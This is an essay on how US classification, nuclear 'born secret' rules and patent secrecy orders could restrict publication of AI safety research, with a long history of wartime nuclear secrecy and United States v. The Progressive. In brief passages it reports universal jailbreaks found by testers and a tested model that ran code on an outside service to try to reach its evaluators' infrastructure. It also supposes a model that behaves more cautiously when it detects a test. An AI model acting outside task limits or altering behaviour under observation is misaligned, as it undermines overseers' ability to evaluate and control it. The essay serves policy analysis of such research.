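# Classification and Secrecy Rules Applied to AI Safety Research Findings

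## How a research finding can become secret in the United States

AI safety findings are research results about how AI models can cause harm, evade their safeguards or depart from what their developers intended, and about how to prevent this. Several bodies of American law let the government block publication of such findings or limit who may see them. The most familiar is classification, in which an authorised official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure would damage national security. Others cover nuclear data, patent applications, exports and sensitive but unclassified records. Legislators and presidents wrote most of these rules with weapons, codes and spies in mind, long before language models existed. The rules now affect AI research because government agencies have become one of the places where people can study powerful models before their public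 release.

### Access through an intermediary, and what comes out of it

A researcher can ask a developer directly for access to an unreleased model. However, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators typically get limited model access, technical information and time. Alternatively, a researcher can seek brokered access through a government body or another intermediary.

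The main American intermediary is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to the list of developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

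President Trump opened a second channel on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order applies to "covered frontier models", which are models the government has judged to exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Under a voluntary framework, developers and the government together select "trusted partners" who get these models early. The stated purpose is secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a university laboratory may not qualify. It would also be hard for a laboratory to find out whether it does, because the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, as Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Later in June, OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit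 new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quoted the company as hoping that this would not become "the long-term default".

Some findings from this sort of access concern dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, add persuasion and manipulation, and argue that evaluators should also look for "precursory" capabilities, the milder abilities that appear before a dangerous one develops.

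Other findings concern weaknesses in safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that testers needed minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though every system they tested remained open to some form of bypass. Publishing a figure like that helps an attacker very little. Other researchers need the jailbreak itself to check the result or build a defence, but publishing it would help an attacker a good deal more.

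Findings can also concern misbehaviour, which includes deception, cheating on tests and acting outside the limits of a task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cyber test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

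The remaining findings are about methods for measuring a capability, detecting deception, or training a model not to deceive. In late 2026 the US government treated methods and test results differently. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do without it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) But CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Members of Congress began asking why in August. An agency can leave its own results unpublished without using a secrecy law, so the law matters when somebody outside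 the agency wants to publish.

### Ordinary classification, step by step

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for ordinary classification. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can rewrite it without Congress. Lauren Harper writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that executive orders govern the system almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception. No president appears to have replaced the 2009 order as of December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, confirmed in August that the order still defined the rules. Its announcement, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), changed how appeals work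 but not the criteria for classifying information.

The first decision to classify something is "original classification", and four conditions must all hold before an official may make it.

Only officials with the authority to do so can originally classify a finding, so a professor or a company engineer cannot. The President, the Vice President, and the agency heads and other officials whom the President designates have this authority. They can delegate it in writing to other government officials, who must take training every year.

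The government must also own the information, have produced it, have had someone produce it on its behalf, or have it under its control. For AI research, this is the most important condition.

The order lists eight categories of information that can be classified. Two fit AI findings fairly easily. One is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the other is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructures that relate to national security. A third covers the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which would include a result about a model's help with pathogens. No category specifically covers a finding that a model deceives its testers, but the scientific one is probably broad enough. Information that a foreign government supplies in confidence is also a category, and the order presumes that its unauthorised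 disclosure would do damage. If the British institute passed a jailbreak to the US government in confidence, an American official would start from that presumption.

Finally, the official must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, which the order defines as national defence or foreign relations, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official who has significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all must not classify it.

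The time limits on classification are long for this field. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date for declassification, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Developers now replace models within months, so a ten-year secret about one model would remain classified long after that model was replaced, though the underlying weakness may persist in its successors.

The order forbids officials from classifying information in order to conceal violations of law, restrain competition, or prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. A developer's discomfort at a report that its model lies is therefore no ground for classifying the report. The order also bars the classification of basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". Much alignment work looks like basic research, but the protection lapses once an official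 sees a clear relation to national security, and the order does not define basic research. Research into why models behave differently under observation, for example, is easier to connect to national defence when it studies a model that the government has singled out for its hacking ability than when it studies a small open model.

A researcher who thinks an official has got this wrong has limited recourse. The order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. People with authorised access to the information, including those outside the agency, may challenge its status internally and then appeal to an interagency panel. In August 2026 that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, and ISOO traced over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines. The challenge procedure also excludes documents that an author must submit for official review before publication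 (prepublication review) under a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers with brokered access may well have signed such an agreement.

### How secrecy passes from one document to the next

Most classified documents are classified derivatively, without being tested against the four conditions. Anyone who restates or paraphrases classified information, or puts it into a new form, must mark the new document to match the source, and needs no original classification authority to do so. An agency can also issue a classification guide, which lists the classified elements of a subject and the level of each, and people who write about that subject then apply the guide. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The ratio is only a rough indication of scale, because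 the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the agencies' data was so poor that the oversight office stopped publishing the totals.

In AI testing, derivative classification would apply if, for example, an evaluator ran a model on classified questions about attacking power grids and wrote up where it succeeded. Passages that restated the questions would carry the same classification marking. The score might also be classified, if the agency's classification guide lists scores among the classified elements. The rest of the paper, perhaps an observation that the model performs worse when told that humans will read its answers, might contain nothing classified. The Obama administration's order directs the classifier to put a small classified portion into a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate. How much of a paper can circulate depends heavily on how broadly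 the agency drafted its guide.

The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals a relationship among them that meets the standards for classification and that no single item reveals. A survey listing twenty minor safeguard failures could in principle become secret in this way, although the government would still need the required connection to the survey.

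### Why it matters who controls the finding

The order requires this connection to the government both as a condition for classifying and in its definition of "information", which covers only material that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Suppose a professor uses the university's own money to buy an ordinary subscription to a public model and finds a jailbreak. The order does not cover that finding, however dangerous the jailbreak is. A government analyst who discovers the same jailbreak a day later can submit the analyst's own report for classification, but under the order's wording that does not affect the professor's paper.

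A government contract changes the legal position, since a contractor's results are plausibly information produced "for" the government. Under the order, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees who produce information they believe requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order's penalties for disclosing classified information, such as loss of access, apply to the same groups. A researcher on a government contract who believes an unclassified result requires classification can therefore be required to withhold it for a month while the agency decides.

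Grants are less clear, because an agency can pay for a study without commissioning the result. The order counts a grantee's records as agency records only if the terms of the grant give the agency control over them.

Brokered access is a harder case than either. The developer owns the model, the university employs the researcher, and the government has only arranged access, which does not make it the owner or producer of the findings. Its claim would have to rest on "control", which the order does not define. An agreement that let an agency hold the data or approve the manuscript would presumably strengthen that claim, and one that promised the researcher freedom to publish would weaken it. If the government lends the researcher classified prompts, derivative classification applies to anything that restates them, regardless of who paid for the work.

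### Other routes to secrecy

A finding that the executive order doesn't cover may still be restricted in one of five other ways. The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data covers information on nuclear weapons, the production of their fissile material and the use of that material for energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from its creation, whoever creates it, without an official decision. A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified material, held by or for the government, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires to be protected. Export controls can restrict who sees a technology even inside the country. O'Brien reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive that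 blocked foreign nationals from using them. A nondisclosure agreement, which is a private promise to a developer or an agency, can stop publication without anyone having to show that national security is at stake.

These routes can overlap in a single piece of work. For example, a team at an American university might get access to an unreleased model through CAISI and find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to help with tasks it would normally refuse. The team might also find that the model is more cautious when a prompt looks like a test than when it looks like ordinary use. This second finding would cast doubt on every safety test anyone has run on the model, including the government's. Whether the team may publish these findings depends on who paid for the work, whose test questions the team used, what its members signed and whether any of them is a foreign national.

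## 1939–1979: Nuclear research and information that is secret from its creation

American physicists began keeping nuclear results secret before any law required it. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented his early ideas in Britain and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

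### The physicists censor themselves

Weart reconstructed what happened next from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Early in 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

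In March the Columbia group found that fission releases neutrons. German troops had just marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard's allies then cabled Paris, where Frédéric Joliot was running similar experiments. They proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to record the date of each discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists backed the plan, as did the American groups that Szilard's circle had approached.

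Joliot refused because he believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. A press release had also misled his team into thinking the Americans were already publishing the same result. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits that paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

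Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe. In February 1940 he held back his own paper on how a reactor might work, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He recognised that this was a lot to ask of people without a reputation, and suggested a fund to top up their salaries. He also asked the government's uranium committee to act. The only result of its April 1940 meeting was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

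In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee under the National Research Council and wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send it papers on fission before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and passed sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers, promising that these would eventually be published with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any statute or government order.

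At the start, the system failed to keep all sensitive work out of print. Louis Turner of Princeton had agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June the *Physical Review* nonetheless printed a report from Berkeley on neptunium, the first step in Turner's process. The Berkeley researchers had not seen the connection to bombs. The lack of papers that followed also revealed the secrecy. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the nuclear secrecy rules, a Russian expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

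### The graphite measurement

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and the figure was low enough that graphite, a form of carbon, looked usable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request.

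In the traditional account, this silence crippled the German programme. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how strongly German graphite absorbed neutrons and concluded that carbon would not work as a moderator. Germany turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart wrote that publishing the American measurement might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, since it would have exposed Bothe's error.

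Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and disagree. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, an effective target area, which for carbon is a few millibarns. Both sides inferred it from how far neutrons travelled through a block of graphite:

absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

Here N is the density of atoms, L is the distance the neutrons diffuse, and "scattering" is the cross section for a neutron bouncing off a nucleus without being absorbed. Both sides used a scattering value of about 4 barns instead of the modern 4.93, so both overstated absorption by roughly a fifth. Correcting the error lowers the absorption figure for Bothe's graphite from 9.2 millibarns to 7.7. The best American graphite of 1942 comes out at 4.1, and pure carbon at about 3.2.

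Most of the gap between the German and American graphite came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and which heating could not remove. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 millibarns, so Bothe's graphite would have been marginal even if he had measured it perfectly. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle had found the boron by April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged small boron impurities but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. American manufacturers succeeded because they found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

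Fermi's secret number was also less valuable than it seemed. It was 3.0 millibarns, close to the true value, but Park and colleagues think he reached it by mistake, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3.0 from theory in 1939. A published American measurement might have led the Germans to look for impurities some months earlier, but they would still have needed the coke. *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It reasonably concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons.

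Secrecy also hindered the people keeping the secrets. British reactor physicists continued to consider carbon an unlikely choice, and Weart thinks the Columbia measurement could have changed their minds. Officials in the American programme adopted compartmentalisation, telling each person only what their task required. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that this had kept Americans from realising, in autumn 1940, that they could separate enough light uranium (uranium-235) for bombs. British scientists, who could discuss their work freely with each other, worked it out and told Washington in mid-1941.

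The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, handled solutions of highly enriched uranium, which can start an accidental chain reaction if too much collects in one place. The chemist Harold Urey testified at those hearings that the staff learned of the danger only because a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory happened to visit. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports a later account in which the staff already knew of the problem and the original equipment would have been safe, so it is doubtful that the plant came close to an accident. Secrecy rules can still keep people from learning about hazards they are exposed to, and this risk applies to any secret about how a technology fails.

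### What the Atomic Energy Acts made secret

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Nobody could find a workable line between the two. One witness told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how ran into one another "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet espionage in early 1946 also hardened opinion, and the Atomic Energy Act, which became law that August, controlled the whole subject.

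The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced it and is still in force. Restricted Data, under the 1954 Act, means "all data concerning" any of these:

1. the design, manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Whether a fact is covered does not depend on how dangerous it is or who discovered it.

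This is why lawyers and officials call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". A document that fits the definition has that status as soon as someone writes it. Officials decide whether a given document fits, but in principle they are recognising a status it already has. They have to weigh the danger only when they consider releasing it.

The arrangement made more sense in 1946 than it might seem to now. The government then controlled uranium mining, owned essentially all the country's fissionable material and ran the laboratories, so almost every new fact about atomic energy came from a secret government project. The doctrine also bars a scientist from sending a discovery to a journal before an official has decided whether it should be secret.

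Even the nuclear authorities found classification from creation unworkable in some areas. Under rules dating from 1967 and 1972, researchers could study new methods of separating isotopes without classification until a method showed "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* jokingly describes such information as classified at "adolescence" rather than at birth. The exception covers methods other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, which the government already knew to work.

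### How information leaves the category

The US Code provides three ways for information to stop being Restricted Data. The first is declassification, which is allowed when the government decides that it can publish the data "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 Act had required that publication not adversely affect security at all, but Congress loosened the test in 1954 because industry needed the information to build power stations. The Atomic Energy Commission originally had the power to declassify the data, and the Department of Energy has it now.

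Information that leaves the Restricted Data category by the other two routes stays classified under different rules. The Energy and Defense departments can jointly remove data that mainly concerns the military use of weapons and protect it as ordinary defence information. Officials call this material Formerly Restricted Data, a confusing name because it is still classified. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can do the same for information on other countries' nuclear programmes. Since 2013 the government has been able to return some information in both groups to the Restricted Data category.

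For a long time, full declassification could not be reversed, which officials came to regret. Between 1955 and 1978, the government released a great deal of nuclear information to promote civilian power, and some of it helped other countries towards weapons more than anyone had expected. India's 1974 nuclear test increased the concern. In 1981, Congress gave the Energy Department power to restrict certain unclassified information, including previously declassified weapons data. A 1998 regulation went further, allowing the department to classify new information in a subject it had already declassified, provided the new information had not spread widely.

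### Crimes, intent and injunctions

The criminal penalties depend largely on what the person intended or had reason to expect. Under the US Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Anyone who discloses it without that intent but "with reason to believe" that it will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. A companion section makes acquiring Restricted Data a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation.

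The "reason to believe" standard matters most to a scientist or a journalist. It doesn't require a wish to harm the country, and the foreign nation need not be an enemy. An author who hopes an article will promote disarmament could still have reason to believe that a foreign weapons programme would use it.

A separate offence applies to present and former officials, members of the armed forces, government contractors, licensees and their employees. They commit it by knowingly passing Restricted Data to someone they know, or have reason to believe, is not authorised to have it. The prosecutor does not have to show any expected harm to the country. FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2277* gives the penalty as a fine of at most $12,500, with no prison term.

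The government can also act before publication. If the Energy Department judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the US Code's provision on injunctions allows the Attorney General to ask a court to forbid it. Such an order against a publisher is a prior restraint, a government act that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume prior restraints to be unconstitutional.

### Data that private people create

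Unlike the executive order on ordinary classification, the Atomic Energy Act applies even to information that has no connection to the government. A physicist working alone, with no clearance, grant or government document, can create Restricted Data and then cannot legally share it with anyone without authorisation. In theory, the physicist might not even be entitled to keep it.

The government has mostly enforced this by asking people to comply. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they stopped. Neither request led to a court ruling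 on whether the government could have forced them to comply.

A later rule in the Code of Federal Regulations narrowed how the statute is applied, though not the statute itself. It requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether information generated privately in the United States, outside a government contract, is Restricted Data. Neither may delegate the decision. The Secretary first used this procedure in June 2001, for information on SILEX, a laser method of separating isotopes.

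Requiring a Secretary's signature is in tension with the idea that the information is secret from its creation, because such information should not need a signature to be secret. In practice, the rule makes it unlikely that a private researcher will face an official claim that has not had senior review. The statute's prohibition remains, however, and the department wrote the procedure itself and could revise it.

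### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, refused to comply. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had set out to show that the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb was a sham. He pieced the design together from published literature, visits to weapons plants and conversations with people who knew the subject, asking more precise questions as he learned more. He then wrote an article for the magazine entitled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

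On 27 February the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Within days officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer answered that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly went to court, and the government sued the next day. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and heard full argument on 26 March.

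The defendants argued that the article held only what any diligent person could find, and that other nations had or could get the information. The government replied first that a core of the article had never appeared in print. Its second argument implied that an author could create a secret by combining known facts. As Warren (1979) described it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the government claimed the power to classify and censor even public information if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

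Warren did not have to accept the second argument in its pure form, because he found that some concepts in the article were not public. Bethe, whose own article the government had censored 29 years earlier, had sworn the same in an affidavit. But Warren was sympathetic to the idea that synthesis adds something. He wrote that Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant facts and make the right guesses. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

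Warren thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. It could, however, help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and build one sooner. He pointed out that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test. He also recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left neutron multiplication out of their equation and that nobody had noticed for about a year, which suggests that missing a simple idea can delay even experts.

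Warren distinguished the case on three grounds from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. That history described events at least three years old, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute had specifically covered the material, whereas the Atomic Energy Act specifically covered the material in the article. Warren held that the Act was not vague or overbroad as applied to the article, and that its ban on communicating Restricted Data included publishing it in a magazine.

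Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously injure free speech, but later courts or legislators could correct that error, while wrongly allowing publication could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could undo. He compared the technical passages to wartime troop movements, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government could keep out of the press. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

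The stakes make this reasoning persuasive but also vulnerable, because almost any probability of the end of civilisation will outweigh the value of publishing a magazine article. Warren's findings supported only the much smaller claim that the article might speed up some countries' programmes. He had also declined to appoint independent experts because he thought they would only add to the opinions on both sides, and he conceded that intelligent and patriotic people held "diametrically opposite opinions" on the questions before him.

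Before ruling, Judge Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists, which foresaw similar disputes over other technologies such as recombinant DNA, had suggested that they settle out of court. The plea failed, according to the newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction against the technical passages.

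The injunction lasted about six months. In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter that revealed much of the same information. Its writer, Charles Hansen, was a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons. The government dropped its case, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeals on 1 October without deciding them. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

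The lawsuit itself had helped confirm that the article was accurate. In his published findings, Warren described it as more comprehensive and accurate than anything in the public literature. A foreign weapons designer who later read it therefore no longer had to wonder whether Morland, a freelance writer, had got the physics right.

### The student who designed a bomb

At least one outsider had tried before Morland. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used unclassified sources to design a plutonium bomb on paper for a course. The press called him the "A-Bomb Kid", and retellings often add that the government classified his paper.

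There is reason to doubt this. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reviews the disputes over privately generated data, including the censored Bethe article, the centrifuge companies and *The Progressive*, but does not list Phillips among them. The omission is not conclusive, because the review could have missed a decision that was made quietly. The claim is also ambiguous. If the paper contained weapon design data that the government had not declassified, it was Restricted Data as soon as Phillips wrote it, whether or not an official ever read it. If he only rearranged declassified facts, calling it secret would depend on the theory of synthesis that the government argued before Warren three years later.

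### Whether the doctrine works

The best argument for born secrecy is that even temporary secrecy can delay another country's weapons programme by several years, which leaves room for diplomacy and defence. The government's regrets after India's test are some evidence that released information can matter. The slow spread of the hydrogen bomb is weaker evidence than Warren suggested, because by his own account a country also needs heavy industry and a corps of specialists, and the lack of these may have held back more governments than secrecy did.

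Critics object, first, to the breadth of "all data concerning" weapons and nuclear energy. Read literally, the phrase covers even elementary physics unless the government has released it, and an outsider may have no reliable way to learn exactly what it has released. Warren rejected the charge of vagueness, but the article before him described how a hydrogen bomb works, and its editor had told the department that it contained weapon design information. The charge would be harder to reject if the case concerned a student's calculation about neutron absorption.

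The doctrine's constitutionality is also doubtful when the government applies it to people who never had access to government secrets. Warren's injunction was a preliminary order from a trial court, and no higher court reviewed it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* identifies the case as the only one in which the government has sued a private party over Restricted Data. A future court would therefore have only Warren's opinion to consult and would not be bound by it.

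The most damaging objection may be that others can rediscover the same information independently. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1965 that "Science cannot for long be kept under lock and key", since other countries had their own uranium and scientists. Morland and Hansen made a similar point with far fewer resources. The objection is strongest for ideas, which a clever person can reconstruct from hints. It is weaker for detailed engineering data from decades of tests. A secrecy law that concentrated on such data would cover more information that can be kept secret, and would be less likely to be undermined by a magazine article.

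### Why the doctrine stops at nuclear subjects

Born secrecy applies only to the three nuclear subjects in the statutory definition. Government testing of language models has since raised the question of whether a model's weights or outputs could contain Restricted Data, but that would depend on their nuclear content. General methods for getting past a model's safeguards, evidence that a model deceives its testers, and a model's ability to help with a biological weapon all fall outside the definition, however dangerous they may be.

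An agency cannot extend the category to cover such findings. The 1954 Act gives the nuclear authorities no power to restrict information except "as granted by this or any other law". The executive order does not cover purely private findings either. Making AI findings secret from their creation, whoever produces them, would require a new statute, and anyone proposing one would have to address the constitutional law of prior restraint.

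Its drafters would have McMahon's difficulty separating basic science from dangerous technique, in a field where the same experiment often yields both. The 1946 Act was also easy to administer because it extended wartime controls over a subject that existed almost entirely inside government laboratories. AI research is not confined in that way, since private companies build the leading models and anyone with a computer can study the openly released ones.

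## 1951–1999: Secrecy orders on inventions and the dispute over cryptography research

Congress has also let the government bar people from disclosing privately developed ideas outside nuclear science, but only after someone applies for a patent. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time. In return, the inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, and the Patent Office publishes the description. In 1917 Congress let the Commissioner of Patents withhold patents during wartime if publishing them might help the enemy.

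In 1940 Congress dropped the condition that inventions could be ordered secret only in wartime, and in 1942 it extended the power to issue secrecy orders for the rest of the war. By 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end that power, which would have exposed the inventions then under secrecy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system permanent. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), an investigative report by the House Committee on Government Operations, concluded that Congress had never worked out why peacetime inventions should be secret.

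### From application to secrecy order

Patent Office staff with security clearances screen every application against lists of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. The government classifies the current lists. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes a 1971 list that the Federation of American Scientists obtained through a freedom of information request. It included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable rafts. Officials blacked out almost all of the later lists before releasing them, so inventors cannot check whether their subject is on one.

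Under the US Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the procedure for obtaining a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a "property interest" in the invention. If it does, the interested agency can obtain an order by stating that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. If it does not, the Commissioner first identifies applications whose disclosure might be detrimental and shows them to the defence agencies, one of which must conclude that disclosure "would be" detrimental. In both cases, the Commissioner must issue the order when the agency asks for it.

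These tests are easier to meet than the test for ordinary classification, which requires officials to be able to identify or describe the damage they expect. The Act requires only the opinion of an agency head, and the House committee found that the Defense Department had delegated this judgment far down the ranks. Patent Office staff could do little except point out that the material was already in print. They persuaded agencies to withdraw 15 orders this way in 1979, according to testimony in the House Committee on Government Operations' hearings, also titled *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981).

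It is unclear how large a stake in an invention counts as a property interest. A government contract may give an agency only a non-exclusive right to use the invention. A lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress in 1951 whether that was enough, and by 1980 neither Congress nor any court had answered. For a researcher with government funding, the answer determines whether an agency must believe that disclosure would do harm or only that it might.

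### What an order forbids

*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) enclosed a copy of a secrecy order that the University of Wisconsin's patent foundation had received. The order forbade the applicants to disclose the invention, or any unpublished detail of it, to anyone who did not already know about it. They had to warn people they had already told, but if someone was a foreign national or had learned of the invention abroad, they had to say nothing about the order and give the Commissioner that person's name and address. A separate permit let them discuss the work with government officials directly concerned with it, and with as few colleagues as possible on work for government use.

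Anyone who knowingly and wilfully violates a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The Commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, which forfeits the inventor's claims against the government. The Patent Office told Congress in 1980 that an order stays in force until it expires or the agency withdraws it, even if the inventor drops the application.

Secrecy orders expire after a year, but the agency can renew them indefinitely if it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime they last until a year after hostilities end, and in a national emergency until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950 that remained in force until 1978, so agencies did not have to review their orders for 27 years. One application filed in 1933 had been under an order since 1947.

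An inventor also cannot avoid the Act by applying for a patent in another country. Under the US Code, anyone who wants to file abroad for an invention made in the United States needs a licence from the Commissioner, unless six months have passed since they filed in the United States. If the invention is under a secrecy order, the agency that requested the order must agree to the licence. An inventor who files without a licence can lose the American patent, and doing so wilfully carries the same maximum penalties as breaking a secrecy order. The rule depends on where the invention was made, so it covers a foreign researcher in an American laboratory.

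### Appeals and compensation

An applicant can ask for the order to be withdrawn and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely because applicants may not know why an agency objected to their work. Between 1958 and 1980, only three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and the agencies dropped all three orders before the Secretary ruled. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was justified or whether the Act violated the First Amendment.

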